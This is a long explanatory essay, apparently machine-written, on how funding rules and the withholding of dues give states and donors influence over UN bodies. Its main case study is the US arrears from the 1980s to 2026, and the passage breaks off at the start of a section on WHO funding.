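# How funding gives states and donors influence over international authorities

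## How international bodies are paid for, and how payment becomes influence

International organisations such as the United Nations cannot tax anyone, so they depend mostly on money from states and, to a smaller extent, private donors. A payer that can stop its money, direct it or attach conditions to it can influence what an organisation does. In February 2025, weeks after a new administration took office in Washington, the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, was removing references to gender-based violence, reproductive rights and diversity from its website. *Scoop* (Lynch, 2025), an article for the development news site Devex, described the edits as an apparent effort to avoid steep American budget cuts. The edits went further than the administration's instruction to IOM and other agencies, which was to stop diversity work in programmes that the United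 States paid for.

Any new world authority would face the same problem, including those proposed to inspect AI development and enforce limits on it. Somebody would have to pay for the inspectors, and the terms of payment would affect whom they could offend without risking their funding.

### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state is legally required to pay, set by an agreed formula. Anything else a state or private donor gives is a voluntary contribution, which the giver may start or stop as it chooses. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), the standard statistical report on UN income, divides voluntary contributions into core funding, which the body may spend on anything in its approved budget, and earmarked funding, which it must spend on a purpose, place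 or project the donor names. *Financing the United Nations* (Baumann and Haug, 2024) explains that a core contribution loses its "national identity" once it enters the pool, whereas an earmark rests on a contract between one donor and the agency.

A trust fund is an account that an international body manages for donors, separate from its core budget and under rules agreed with them. UN statistics mostly count such money as earmarked, but a trust fund can have many donors and its own governing committee, so a single organisation may contain dozens of these committees, each with different members. Finally, some bodies have their own income, meaning levies, fees, royalties or investment returns that they collect without asking states for a contribution. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) gives the UN agencies for telecommunications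 and intellectual property as examples of bodies that sell services.

*Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) reports that the UN system took in $68.3 billion in 2024. Of this, $41.4 billion was earmarked and $13.8 billion was assessed, while voluntary core money and own income came to about $5.3 billion each. The United States supplied $14.3 billion, so the system's largest-payer share (the part of a body's yearly income that comes from its biggest single payer) was about 21 per cent. Tamonan gives 30.6 per cent, which does not fit the totals in the same article. Single agencies can depend far more on one payer. The World Food Programme received $4.4 billion of its $10.4 billion, or 42 per cent, from the United States.

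### Setting the dues and passing the budget

Each state's bill comes from a table of percentages called the scale of assessments, which the UN General Assembly renews every three years. *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, the resolution for 2025 to 2027, reaffirms that states share the costs "broadly according to capacity to pay". The calculation starts from a state's share of world income, averaged over periods of three and six years. It then includes an allowance for foreign debt and a discount for states whose income per head is below the world average. The discount is 80 per cent of the shortfall, so if a state's income per head is half the average, its share falls by 40 per cent. Richer states make up the difference.

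Limits on each state's share are applied last. The draft that the UN General Assembly voted on set a minimum of 0.001 per cent, a maximum of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22 per cent for any state. The Assembly adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5. Only the United States pays the 22 per cent maximum. China is next at 20.004 per cent, according to the United Nations table of rates. Both pay a larger share of peacekeeping costs (26.2 and 23.8 per cent in 2025), because the permanent members of the Security Council cover discounts for poorer states.

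Most other UN bodies copy this scale, though they don't have to. Baumann and Haug describe some exceptions. The International Maritime Organization divides 85 per cent of its dues according to the size of each member's merchant fleet, and the Universal Postal Union lets each state choose its class of contribution, from one unit to fifty.

The yearly budget is decided separately. The Secretary-General proposes it, a committee of all members (the Fifth Committee) negotiates it, and the Assembly adopts it. At the end of 2025, the Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. Bernama's *UN General Assembly Adopts US$3.45 Bln Programme Budget for 2026* (2025) reports that it largely followed the Secretary-General's proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent. Under this budget, the United States, which pays the scale's maximum rate, owes roughly $760 million, and a state on the minimum rate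 owes about $34,500.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can pass a budget with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. But Baumann and Haug explain that the Assembly has sought consensus since the 1980s, when it gave way to American pressure, and that members now argue over individual mid-level posts. The regular budget made up only about $3 billion of the UN system's $74 billion in 2022. Goetz and Patz point out in *Resourcing International Organizations* (2017) that in some bodies, including the World Health Organization, an adopted budget is a target for income and spending, and the staff still have to raise the money.

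### Three levers

A payer can cut or delay its total contribution. Voluntary donors can do this lawfully and easily. Withholding, which means deliberately not paying an assessed contribution rather than paying it late, breaches Article 17 of the UN Charter. The debt accumulates as arrears, but the UN's only means of collecting them is to suspend the vote of a state that falls far enough behind. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026) says that the United States has withheld most of its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping since January 2025 and has ended most of its voluntary funding.

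Funding cuts affect more than the work that a payer dislikes. One agency told MOPAN, a network of donor states that assesses international bodies, that it had laid off more than 30 per cent of its staff. Its projects had lost their funding, so it also lost the overhead charges that helped to pay for its core capacity. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, planned to eliminate about 3,500 posts. Finance officials expect revenue across the whole UN system to fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027, according to FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, a meeting report from a federation of UN staff associations. A total cut is an imprecise way to change one policy, and it works only for large payers, because a state on the minimum rate contributes too little for its refusal to have much effect on the budget.

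Donors also have a subtler form of influence, which is to earmark money for particular purposes. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) summarises a study of earmarked funding by 37 rich donor countries between 1990 and 2020. Far-right governments gave international organisations about 30 per cent less than other governments did, with less for UNHCR, which protects refugees, and more for IOM, which manages migration. Their UNHCR funding went unusually often to projects for returning migrants, which is not the agency's primary objective. UN agencies will not run a project that serves only one nationality or religion, so governments that want such projects tend to pay for them through their own aid programmes. Donors who earmark are therefore choosing among things a body is already allowed to do, but over many years their choices can determine what it mostly does.

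The remaining way for donors to gain influence is to make renewed funding depend on the recipient's conduct. In December 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work, a small fraction of what it had given in the past, and the pledge came with a warning to "adapt, shrink or die" (Keaten and Lee, 2025). A more exact example is the Mexico City Policy, an American rule against funding abortion care abroad. Human Rights Watch describes an expanded version that also bars recipients, now including UN agencies, from recognising diverse gender identities and from some work against racial discrimination. Unlike an earmark, which directs how an agency uses the donor's money, this kind of rule sets conditions an agency must meet to receive any. Recipients can refuse such terms, though refusing is expensive, and Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, said in April 2026 that he would.

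The sources of income differ in which of these levers they give, and to whom.

| Source of income | Cutting or delaying the total | Directing the spending | Tying renewal to conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Any member, but only in breach of its obligation | All members together, through the budget | No member lawfully; a large payer in practice, by withholding |
| Voluntary core contribution | Each donor | All members together | Each donor |
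| Earmarked contribution | Each donor | Each donor alone | Each donor |
| Trust fund | Each donor to the fund | The fund's donors, under its rules | The fund's donors, singly or together |
| Own income | Customers, and members if they can change the fees | The governing body | Customers to a small degree, members through the fee rules |

Assessed funding therefore partly protects UN bodies even from a hostile contributor. When the White House announced in January 2026 that it would stop participating in or funding a long list of UN bodies, UN News' *What the US withdrawal from UN bodies could mean for climate* (2026) noted that several of them are funded wholly or partly from the regular budget. The United States cannot unilaterally remove one office from that budget, but it can refuse to pay into the budget as a whole, in which case every office shares the loss.

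### One agent, many principals

Political scientists usually describe these relations with a model borrowed from economics, in which a principal gives an agent a task to carry out. The agent knows more about the work than the principal and may want different things, so the principal relies on instructions, monitoring and the threat of ending the arrangement. Here the member states are the principals, and the organisation's staff, led by a director or secretary-general, are the agent.

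An international body that answers to 193 member states has more freedom than one that answers to a single state, because the members have to agree before they can give an order or punish disobedience. Where they disagree, the staff can often do what they think best. In February 2025, for example, American officials asked UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to strip "gender ideology" and diversity language from its work plans for five countries (Lynch, 2025, *The Trump administration takes war on DEI and gender global*). But delegates from the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere called on UN agencies to ignore the request, according to *Trump Assault on Gender Ideology and DEI Shocks United Nations*, an account by C-Fam, a campaign group that sided with the Americans.

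An international body's freedom to decide how to spend its money depends on how donors provide it. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) argue that donors that pool their core contributions must control them collectively, which dilutes each donor's influence, while earmarking lets a donor restrict the use of its own share. For example, suppose ten members each pay 10 into a budget of 100 and decide how to spend it by simple majority, with one vote each. A member that wants to move money from inspections to training needs five others to agree, but it can earmark its own 10 for training without their support.

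Because money is fungible, a body can sometimes offset an earmark. Suppose it already meant to spend 30 on training. It can accept 10 earmarked for training, move 10 of its core money elsewhere, and end up with the budget it wanted. An earmark changes the budget only when the body has too little core money to offset it, as is now the case at many UN agencies. Core funding made up 90 per cent of the UN Development Programme's funding in the 1970s, but by 2021 83 per cent was earmarked, according to Baumann and Haug. Across the development agencies, core money mainly pays for administration, while earmarked money pays for programmes. A MOPAN review cites an evaluation which found that persistently high earmarking limits the ability of UN teams to adapt to circumstances.

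### Funding rules as forms of government

In *Money and multilateralism*, the political scientist Erin Graham (2015) argues that different funding rules amount to different ways of governing, as well as strengthening or weakening particular states. Under mandatory rules, members decide together what the organisation will do and share the bill, which is what people ordinarily mean by multilateralism. Under restricted voluntary rules, which permit earmarks, each donor decides how its own money is spent. An organisation that runs on such money is financed through a set of bilateral deals, and Graham concludes that the UN has become "increasingly bilateral". Her claim concerns who decides, so it does not depend on donors' motives or judgement.

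Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, argues that although poor states have the same vote as rich ones in most UN bodies, it gives them little influence where the governing body does not allocate the money. Other work suggests that donors understand this. Bayram and Graham (2017), in *Financing the United Nations*, combined two experiments with a history of American funding from 1945 to the 1980s, and found that a state tends to favour voluntary contributions when it disagrees with the governing majority about policy or cost, and mandatory ones when it agrees. Graham's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* shows that in climate finance, wealthy states use weighted votes at funds attached to development banks and press for permissive earmarking rules at funds inside the UN, where norms of equality are strong.

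Graham's argument seems right about spending but weaker as an account of everything an organisation does. Governing bodies still write mandates and adopt standards, and agencies turn down some money. Goetz and Patz, surveying a collection of studies, judge it "far from clear-cut" how more varied funding affects organisations' power relative to their funders. An organisation with twenty earmarking donors may be less exposed to pressure from any one funder than an organisation that gets half its dues from a single state.

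### The case for the power of the purse

Many governments would not consider this influence a defect. Voters cannot elect or remove the officials of an international body. National parliaments won their authority over kings largely by refusing to vote money, and a legislature that sends its taxpayers' money abroad has a duty to ask what the money achieves. UN members also have equal votes, whatever they pay. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority to pass a budget, which is 129 votes if all 193 members vote. By Baumann and Haug's count, 175 members each paid less than 1 per cent of the regular budget in 2022 to 2024, so states that pay very little could pass a budget over the objections of every large contributor.

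This is a serious argument for giving payers some say over the size of a budget, and for audits and published accounts. It is a weaker argument for letting one donor act alone. A parliament controls its government's spending by majority vote, on behalf of everyone the government serves, whereas a single state that withholds its dues overrides the other members, who have no comparable power over the same officials. A state can also withhold dues to oppose work it merely dislikes, not just to oppose waste. A relief agency may be able to tolerate this, but the problem is much worse for an inspectorate that might have to report a violation by its largest payer.

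### Why influence is hard to observe

Suppose an inspectorate would publish ten critical reports a year if funding were not a concern, but its largest payer would cut off its money if it published more than seven. A director who knows this publishes seven. An outsider sees seven reports, dues paid in full and no threats, just as they would if the director had never wanted to publish more. The payer's influence consists entirely of the three unpublished reports, which do not appear in the accounts.

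Counting threats and cuts is a poor way to measure the influence that funding gives, because a funder has no need for either when staff already do what it wants. Open conflict breaks out when staff misjudge what a funder will tolerate or decide to defy it, or when the funder wants to leave regardless of what staff do.

A correlation between an agency's work and its main donor's wishes can overstate the donor's influence. The donor may have changed the agency, or it may have picked one it already liked, as the far-right governments in the Global Observatory study did when they favoured IOM over UNHCR. Powerful states also have channels other than funding. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* lists weighted votes, privileged access to staff and a greater ability to organise majorities, and a state that pays a fifth of the budget usually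 has most of these too. The funding records are also poor. Goetz and Patz count more than a dozen terms within the UN system for core and non-core money and for types of budget.

Better evidence comes from cases where a funder's demands change abruptly but the body's mandate does not. The edits to IOM's website are a small example. IOM's mission was the same in February 2025 as it had been in December, and the main change was in the government of its largest funder. Even so, Lynch could write only of an "apparent" effort to avoid cuts, because the people who ordered the edits are the ones who know why.

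## Unpaid United States dues to the United Nations

American dues to the UN provide the longest record of a payer withholding money to get something. Since the 1980s, Congress and several presidents have attached demands to those dues, usually in public and often in legislation, so we can compare what they asked for with what they got. The comparison needs care because the UN often changed for other reasons while American dues were unpaid. The United States was also not the first large member to refuse to pay a bill.

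### What the Charter requires

Article 17 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly approve the budget and obliges members to bear the organisation's expenses in the shares the Assembly sets. A member owes its full share even if it voted against the budget or dislikes an item in it. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

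Suppose a state is billed 10 a year and loses its vote in the General Assembly once its debt reaches 20. It reaches that threshold after two years if it pays nothing, or after four if it pays half of each bill. A state can therefore run up a large debt and keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below the threshold. The UN charges no interest on arrears, and a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its seat and veto there however much it owes. No permanent member has ever lost its vote in the Assembly.

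### The Soviet and French refusal

The UN sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt in 1956, after the Suez crisis, and a much larger one to the Congo in 1960. The Congo force cost about $120 million a year, more than the UN's entire regular budget at the time. The General Assembly billed members for both forces through assessed contributions. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the Congo force. Soviet lawyers argued that only the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, could authorise and finance military action. France objected that an Assembly recommendation could not oblige a state to pay for an operation.

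The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (July 1962), the Court decided by nine votes to five that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organisation under Article 17. It reasoned that the article covers more than routine administration, and that the Charter reserves only coercive action to the Security Council. Neither force had been sent to coerce a state. The Court added that spending on one of the UN's stated purposes is presumed lawful. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December, but advisory opinions do not bind states, and neither government paid.

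By late 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year threshold, and France reached it in January 1965. The United States insisted that the Assembly apply Article 19. Moscow hinted that it might leave the UN if that happened, so the members agreed to hold the session without voting. The Assembly's president announced decisions that nobody objected to, and delegates settled elections to the Security Council through private consultations. Albania, which had fallen out with Moscow, forced one vote in February 1965. The Americans treated it as procedural and did not object.

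The United States had argued hardest for binding dues, but in August 1965 its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, accepted that the Assembly would not enforce the article. He added that if other members could exempt themselves from paying for certain activities, the United States reserved the same option, because there could be "no double standard".

Moscow got most of what it wanted. The Assembly stopped creating peacekeeping forces, and the Security Council authorised all the later ones. Withholding was only part of the reason. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN by the mid-1960s, and the United States, which could no longer count on a majority in the Assembly, had also come to prefer the Council. The Soviet debt lasted until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced that it would pay roughly $200 million for past peacekeeping because it wanted a stronger UN, not because of Article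 19.

### Weighted votes and the budget reform of 1986

By the early 1980s American complaints had moved from individual operations to the size of the whole budget. The United States paid 25 per cent of it and had one vote out of 159. Congress had already withheld small sums, such as the American share of programmes that benefited the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Reagan administration also began paying dues late. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues: U.S. Funding to the U.N. System*, a guide for members of Congress, traces this practice, which still delays some American payments by a year, to Reagan's withholding. Some of the American debt that the UN reports each year is therefore due to late payment and not to a demand the United States is pressing.

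In August 1985 Congress went much further, passing an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that barred the government from paying more than 20 per cent of the UN's budget until members had votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. Because the American share was 25 per cent, this held back a fifth of each year's bill, or a little over $40 million. General cuts in federal spending and further delays added to the shortfall, and by the end of the decade the United States owed the regular budget more than $300 million.

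The Assembly could not have granted this demand alone, because the Charter gives each member one vote and can be amended only if two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, ratify the change. In December 1986 the Assembly instead asked the Committee for Programme and Coordination, a smaller body on which the United States sat, to agree on a total before the Secretary-General drafted the budget. The committee worked by consensus, so one member could block a total it thought too high. The Assembly kept its legal right to outvote large contributors but, as Baumann and Haug describe, has since tried not to use it. In 1986 it also endorsed a plan to cut posts by 15 per cent over three years.

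Congress then rewrote its law so that payment depended on consensus budgeting instead of weighted votes. In September 1988 Reagan released $44 million and ordered a plan for paying the rest, but paying it off took years. The reform came 16 months after the amendment and directly addressed the complaint behind it, so withholding was very probably a cause, though not the only one. Japan, another large payer, had proposed the expert group that designed the reform, and the Soviet Union also wanted a smaller budget.

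### The cap on peacekeeping dues

In 1994 Congress passed a law that capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the total, while the UN was charging the United States more than 30 per cent. The same law withheld part of the regular dues until the UN had an independent inspector. The General Assembly created an internal oversight office that July, but it never lowered the peacekeeping rate to 25 per cent.

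Whenever the UN charges the United States a larger share of the peacekeeping budget than Congress's cap allows it to pay, the difference becomes debt. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) gives the current American rate as 26.15 per cent, which is 1.15 points above the 25 per cent cap. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, that difference comes to about $62 million a year. Congress has lifted the cap in some years and let the debt grow in others.

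The American rate fell from above 30 per cent to about 26, partly through a negotiation in 2000 in which the cap was one of the American demands. The later part of the fall would have happened without any American law, because China took over more of the cost of poorer states' discounts. The permanent members of the Security Council divide that cost in proportion to their regular dues, and China's share of regular dues rose from about 3 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent as its economy grew.

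### The Helms-Biden bargain

By the end of 1998 the United States owed the UN about $1.3 billion by the UN's count, and risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. In 1999 Congress passed a law, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden, which offered to settle $926 million of the debt in three instalments. The United States would pay $819 million in cash and forgive $107 million that the UN owed it. Each instalment had conditions. The most important were that the American share of the regular budget fall from 25 to 22 per cent and its share of peacekeeping costs fall to 25 per cent. For the last instalment, Congress wanted the regular budget share to fall further, to 20 per cent.

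In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share that any state pays to 22 per cent. This left a shortfall of about $34 million in the next year's budget. The American media owner Ted Turner covered it with a gift, so other governments' dues did not rise for another year. The Assembly also began to reduce the American share of peacekeeping costs, though not to 25 per cent. Congress accepted this, but did not release the second and largest instalment until October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September had made the administration keen to have the UN's support. Congress later dropped its demand for 20 per cent.

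In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Schaefer (2026) calls this the most prominent success of withholding. Schaefer is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He is right that withholding worked. The Assembly was due to revise the scale in 2000 anyway, but the usual formula, based on capacity to pay, would have raised the United States' share because the country earned more than a quarter of the world's income. The 22 per cent maximum is still in force. On the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, the three-point cut shifts about $104 million to other members.

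Even so, debt may not have been essential to winning a lower share. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, the American share was nearly 40 per cent in the UN's early years. It had fallen to 25 per cent by 1974. Congress had legislated in 1972 to pay no more than that, and the Assembly agreed to the new maximum the same year, before the limit took effect. East and West Germany were about to join, and their dues would allow the American share to fall without raising anyone else's. The threat to pay less was enough in 1972, when the reduction cost other members little. The reduction in 2000 cost them more, and the United States could offer to pay its debt in exchange.

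### UNESCO after 2011

Two American laws, passed in 1990 and 1994, forbid the government from funding any UN body that admits Palestine as a full member. On 31 October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States, which supplied 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, or about $80 million a year, immediately cancelled a payment of $60 million. UNESCO had to plan to spend $507 million in 2014 and 2015 instead of the $653 million its members had approved. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference.

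Palestine stayed a member of UNESCO. The laws gave the president no power to waive the ban on funding, so American diplomats had nothing to bargain with. To recover the money, UNESCO's members would have had to reverse a vote that most of them had cast on principle, knowing about the American laws. When the United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, it owed more than $600 million. It returned in 2023, after Congress allowed a waiver, and began to pay the arrears even though Palestine was still a member. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again.

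The laws may have had more effect on other agencies. For years after 2011, Palestinian leaders held back from applying to most of them, and UN officials had warned publicly about the harm another cut-off would do. UNESCO's losses made the threat believable. But any such influence would be hard to see, because it would consist of applications that were never made, and Palestinian leaders had other reasons to be cautious.

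### No payment in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day review of American membership in all international organisations. According to Schaefer, the administration limited funding during the review to avoid paying for bodies it might leave. The review overran by many months. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the administration paid the UN nothing in 2025. The administration also withdrew from other parts of the UN system, including the World Health Organization.

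The UN was short of cash before this. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) dates the shortfalls to at least 2019. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reports that the UN began 2025 with a deficit of $135 million and had collected 66.2 per cent of the year's dues by the end of September, compared with 78.1 per cent at the same point in 2024. It also lists China, Russia and Mexico among the 57 members that had not yet paid in full. Most late payers, however, could be expected to pay eventually.

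Secretary-General António Guterres started a cost-cutting programme called UN80 in March 2025. That October he cut his proposed 2026 budget by $577 million, or 15 per cent, to $3.238 billion. The Assembly adopted $3.45 billion, about $210 million more than he had asked for. The 15 per cent cut that many accounts report is therefore the one he proposed. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) puts the adopted budget about 7 per cent below the previous year's. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026.

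Late that month Guterres warned all 193 ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the start of February the United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget, including $827 million for 2025 and $767 million for 2026, according to The Star's *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much* (2026). It owed another $2.4 billion for peacekeeping. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, promised a significant down payment within weeks. The payment was $160 million, about a fifth of one year's regular dues.

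The administration reportedly did not circulate a list of specific terms until April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States would pay a "significant" part of its debt that year if the Secretary-General changed the staff pension system, abolished more senior posts and carried out other reforms. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, replied that dues are treaty obligations and cannot be subject to conditions. China Daily's *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026) reports his answer and says the United States also wanted to limit China's contributions to certain UN-managed funds.

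In May the UN's management chief, Catherine Pollard, told the General Assembly's budget committee, known as the Fifth Committee, that the regular budget had enough cash to meet its legal obligations until the middle of August, according to a UN meeting record. On 4 August the US State Department notified Congress that it planned to pay the UN $850 million, with $725 million going to the regular budget and $125 million to peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some Republicans in Congress objected that the UN had not done enough to earn the money.

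Most of the money arrived. *Dujarric*, a report by Karymova (2026) for the Russian news site Vesti, quotes the spokesman as confirming payments of $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and the full $725 million for the regular budget four days later. The total of $827 million was $23 million less than the amount in the notice. China had also paid its regular dues for 2026 by September, so the UN did not run out of money when it had expected to. On 30 September, the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of $4.26 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

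The administration did not explain why it paid when it did. It may have been satisfied with the UN's cuts, or it may have wanted to keep its vote in the General Assembly, which a country can lose under Article 19 if it owes two years' dues. Schaefer puts American dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets at about $2.2 billion for 2026, which makes the threshold roughly $4.4 billion. Without the September payments, the debt would have been almost $5.1 billion; with them, it was slightly below the threshold. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, said in *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report published by KSL, that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 if it made no further payments. New peacekeeping bills could still raise the debt above the threshold. President Trump was also about to address the Assembly, and other, smaller diplomatic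 reasons are possible.

Guterres presented his budget for 2027 to the Fifth Committee on 13 October. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) puts the total at $3.3 billion, which is $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent, below the approved level for 2026. The Assembly usually adopts its budget in the last days of December, after the committee finishes negotiating.

### Credits for money that never arrived

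Until 2026, a 75-year-old UN financial rule made withholding dues more damaging. If the UN spent less than its approved budget in a budget period, it had to return the difference to members as credits against their future dues. This applied even when the UN had underspent because a member had not paid.

If one member owes 22 of a budget of 100 and never pays, the UN receives and spends 78. On paper it has 22 unspent, which it credits to all the members, including the one that paid nothing. The next year's budget is again 100, but the credits reduce the members' total bills to 78. The non-payer again pays nothing, and the others pay 78 per cent of 78, or about 61. In the third year they pay about 47. In reality the credits arrived later and some debtors eventually paid, but refusing a single bill still reduced what the UN could collect from the other members.

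In October 2025 Guterres warned that the UN might have to return $600 million in 2027, about 20 per cent of its budget, and called this "a race to bankruptcy". By the following summer, the estimate for the regular budget was $420 million, to be credited in January 2027. Peacekeeping would have lost $225 million in July 2026 and another $900 million a year later. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, gave these figures in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

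On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Ramanathan compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair, and said the real solution was for every member to pay in full. Still, the change reduces the pressure a member can exert by withholding dues. A dollar withheld now costs the UN a dollar, whereas before it also cost the UN part of the next year's income. The other members could make this change without American money, and it may be one of their more useful responses to non-payment.

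### Is withholding a fair way to get reform?

Schaefer begins his case for withholding dues with the mismatch between members' equal votes and their unequal dues. The United States owes more to the regular and peacekeeping budgets combined than 184 other members put together. He argues that financial pressure has done more than anything else to produce restraint and better oversight at the UN, and the reforms of 1986, 1994 and 2000 support this claim.

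He is less impressed by how the Trump administration has gone about it. By his count, after more than a year of review, the administration had announced decisions on only a quarter of the organisations that the United States had funded over the past decade, mostly without giving reasons. He told the committee that international bodies had grown used to late American payments, but that no payment at all was very disruptive and the uncertainty had weakened American influence. He would have preferred the administration to publish a list of each organisation's faults and tie money to fixing them.

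Opponents of withholding argue that the United States accepted its dues by treaty and has no legal right to attach conditions to paying them. Speaking for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's delegate complained in May 2026 that one member accounted for a disproportionate share of the debt "despite having the capacity to pay". According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress argue that being in arrears makes it harder for the United States to win support for its reforms and leaves room for China and Russia to promote theirs.

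Navarro adds that smaller budgets reduce the UN's spending but do not raise its income. A body that cuts its costs by 7 per cent is still short of cash if its largest contributor sends nothing. The reductions in the regular and peacekeeping budgets will probably save the United States between $135 million and $210 million a year in dues, depending on which figure is used for the previous peacekeeping budget. At that rate, the savings would take at least twenty years to equal the $4.26 billion that the United States still owes, and the UN has to pay its staff without that money in the meantime.

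The United States has linked only a small part of its debt to a stated objection. Reuters reported that it had kept back about $153.4 million as "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million intended for the Human Rights Council and money for the agency that serves Palestinian refugees. The total is less than 4 per cent of what the country owed in September. The rest comes from the peacekeeping cap, late payment and a general refusal to pay.

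### Which demands succeeded

| Episode | Main demand | Outcome | How far withholding explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and France, 1960s | No compulsory dues for forces created by the Assembly | Mostly granted in practice | Partly; the United States also came to prefer the Security Council |
| Kassebaum amendment, 1985 | Budget votes weighted by contribution | Refused, with consensus budgeting as a substitute | Largely, with help from other big payers |
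| Peacekeeping cap, 1994 | A maximum of 25 per cent | Not reached | Part of the fall in 2000 and 2001; China's growth explains much of the rest |
| Helms-Biden law, 1999 | 22 per cent of the regular budget, then 20 | 22 per cent granted, 20 dropped | Almost entirely, together with the offer to pay |
| UNESCO, 2011 | No full membership for Palestine | Refused | Possibly deterred applications elsewhere |
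| Stoppage of 2025 and 2026 | A smaller UN, with changes to pensions and senior posts | Smaller budgets; no settlement of the wider demands by September 2026 | The missing cash forced many of the cuts directly |

The American demands that worked were those the Assembly could meet with an ordinary resolution, at a cost shared by many members. Members gave way on percentages and procedures, but not on equal voting or on who counts as a state, where yielding to one payer would have meant abandoning a position that most of them held. It also mattered whether Washington could say what it would pay and when. The Helms-Biden law listed payments and the conditions for them, though Congress was slow to honour it. Under the UNESCO ban, the only choice was between expelling a member and losing the money.

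The latest episode is harder to judge because the UN has certainly shrunk and the administration takes credit for it. In IANS's *US touts $1 billion in UN cuts* (2026), an unnamed American official claims more than $1 billion in budget cuts and 3,000 fewer headquarters posts, without giving a breakdown. President Trump says Waltz cut "billions", a claim that News Made Clear's *How much was cut from the UN budget?* (2026) examines. The published totals support neither figure. The regular budget fell by about $260 million in 2026. The peacekeeping budget fell to $5.1 billion, a drop of $300 million if the previous figure was $5.4 billion, or about $570 million if Navarro's 10 per cent is right. The two cuts total between about $560 million and $830 million.

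American policy caused much of this, but in two ways that the official's claim does not distinguish. A body may agree to a payer's demand in the hope of being paid, or it may shrink because it has run out of money. The second would happen even if the payer had no views about reform. Guterres announced UN80 a month after Trump ordered the review. The UN had already had cash problems for years, and he defended the cuts as a response to a shortage. Ramanathan gave the same reason for cuts to peacekeeping, where the UN had to reduce operations to match the cash it expected.

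The UN's budget reductions seem to reflect a shortage of money more than members' concessions to American demands, which continued after the reductions had slowed. In late September 2026, the State Department was still pressing for a cut of more than $1 billion and had identified 4,000 posts that could go, according to IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026). Three weeks later, Guterres proposed a budget that was only 1.2 per cent smaller. He had proposed a much deeper cut for 2026 a year earlier, but the UN's cash position had since improved. The Assembly had altered the credit rule in June, and Washington had paid $827 million in September. This is weak evidence, because it is one year's proposal from a Secretary-General about to leave office.

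The more detailed demands have produced little so far. For 2026, Congress required the State Department to seek written agreements giving American auditors access to the financial data of each organisation it funds. The Congressional Research Service reports that by June the department had not concluded any with UN bodies. The department's inspector general found in January that the bureau in charge had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for UN management reform, so American officials had no reliable way to measure the reform in whose name they had withheld billions of dollars.

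## The World Health Organization and its donors

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, gets most of its money from voluntary gifts rather than dues. WHO's founders expected dues to fund it. Gifts became the main source because governments refused for decades to raise their dues but were willing to pay for projects they chose themselves.

### From dues to gifts

Each member state has one vote in the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. The Assembly approves a budget every two years and divides the dues among members by a scale almost identical to the UN's. According to PHM (2026), a briefing by a network of health campaigners, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the Assembly in May 2026 that voluntary contributions made up only 20 per cent of WHO's budget when it introduced them in 1950. Dues still supplied three-quarters of revenue in the 1970s.

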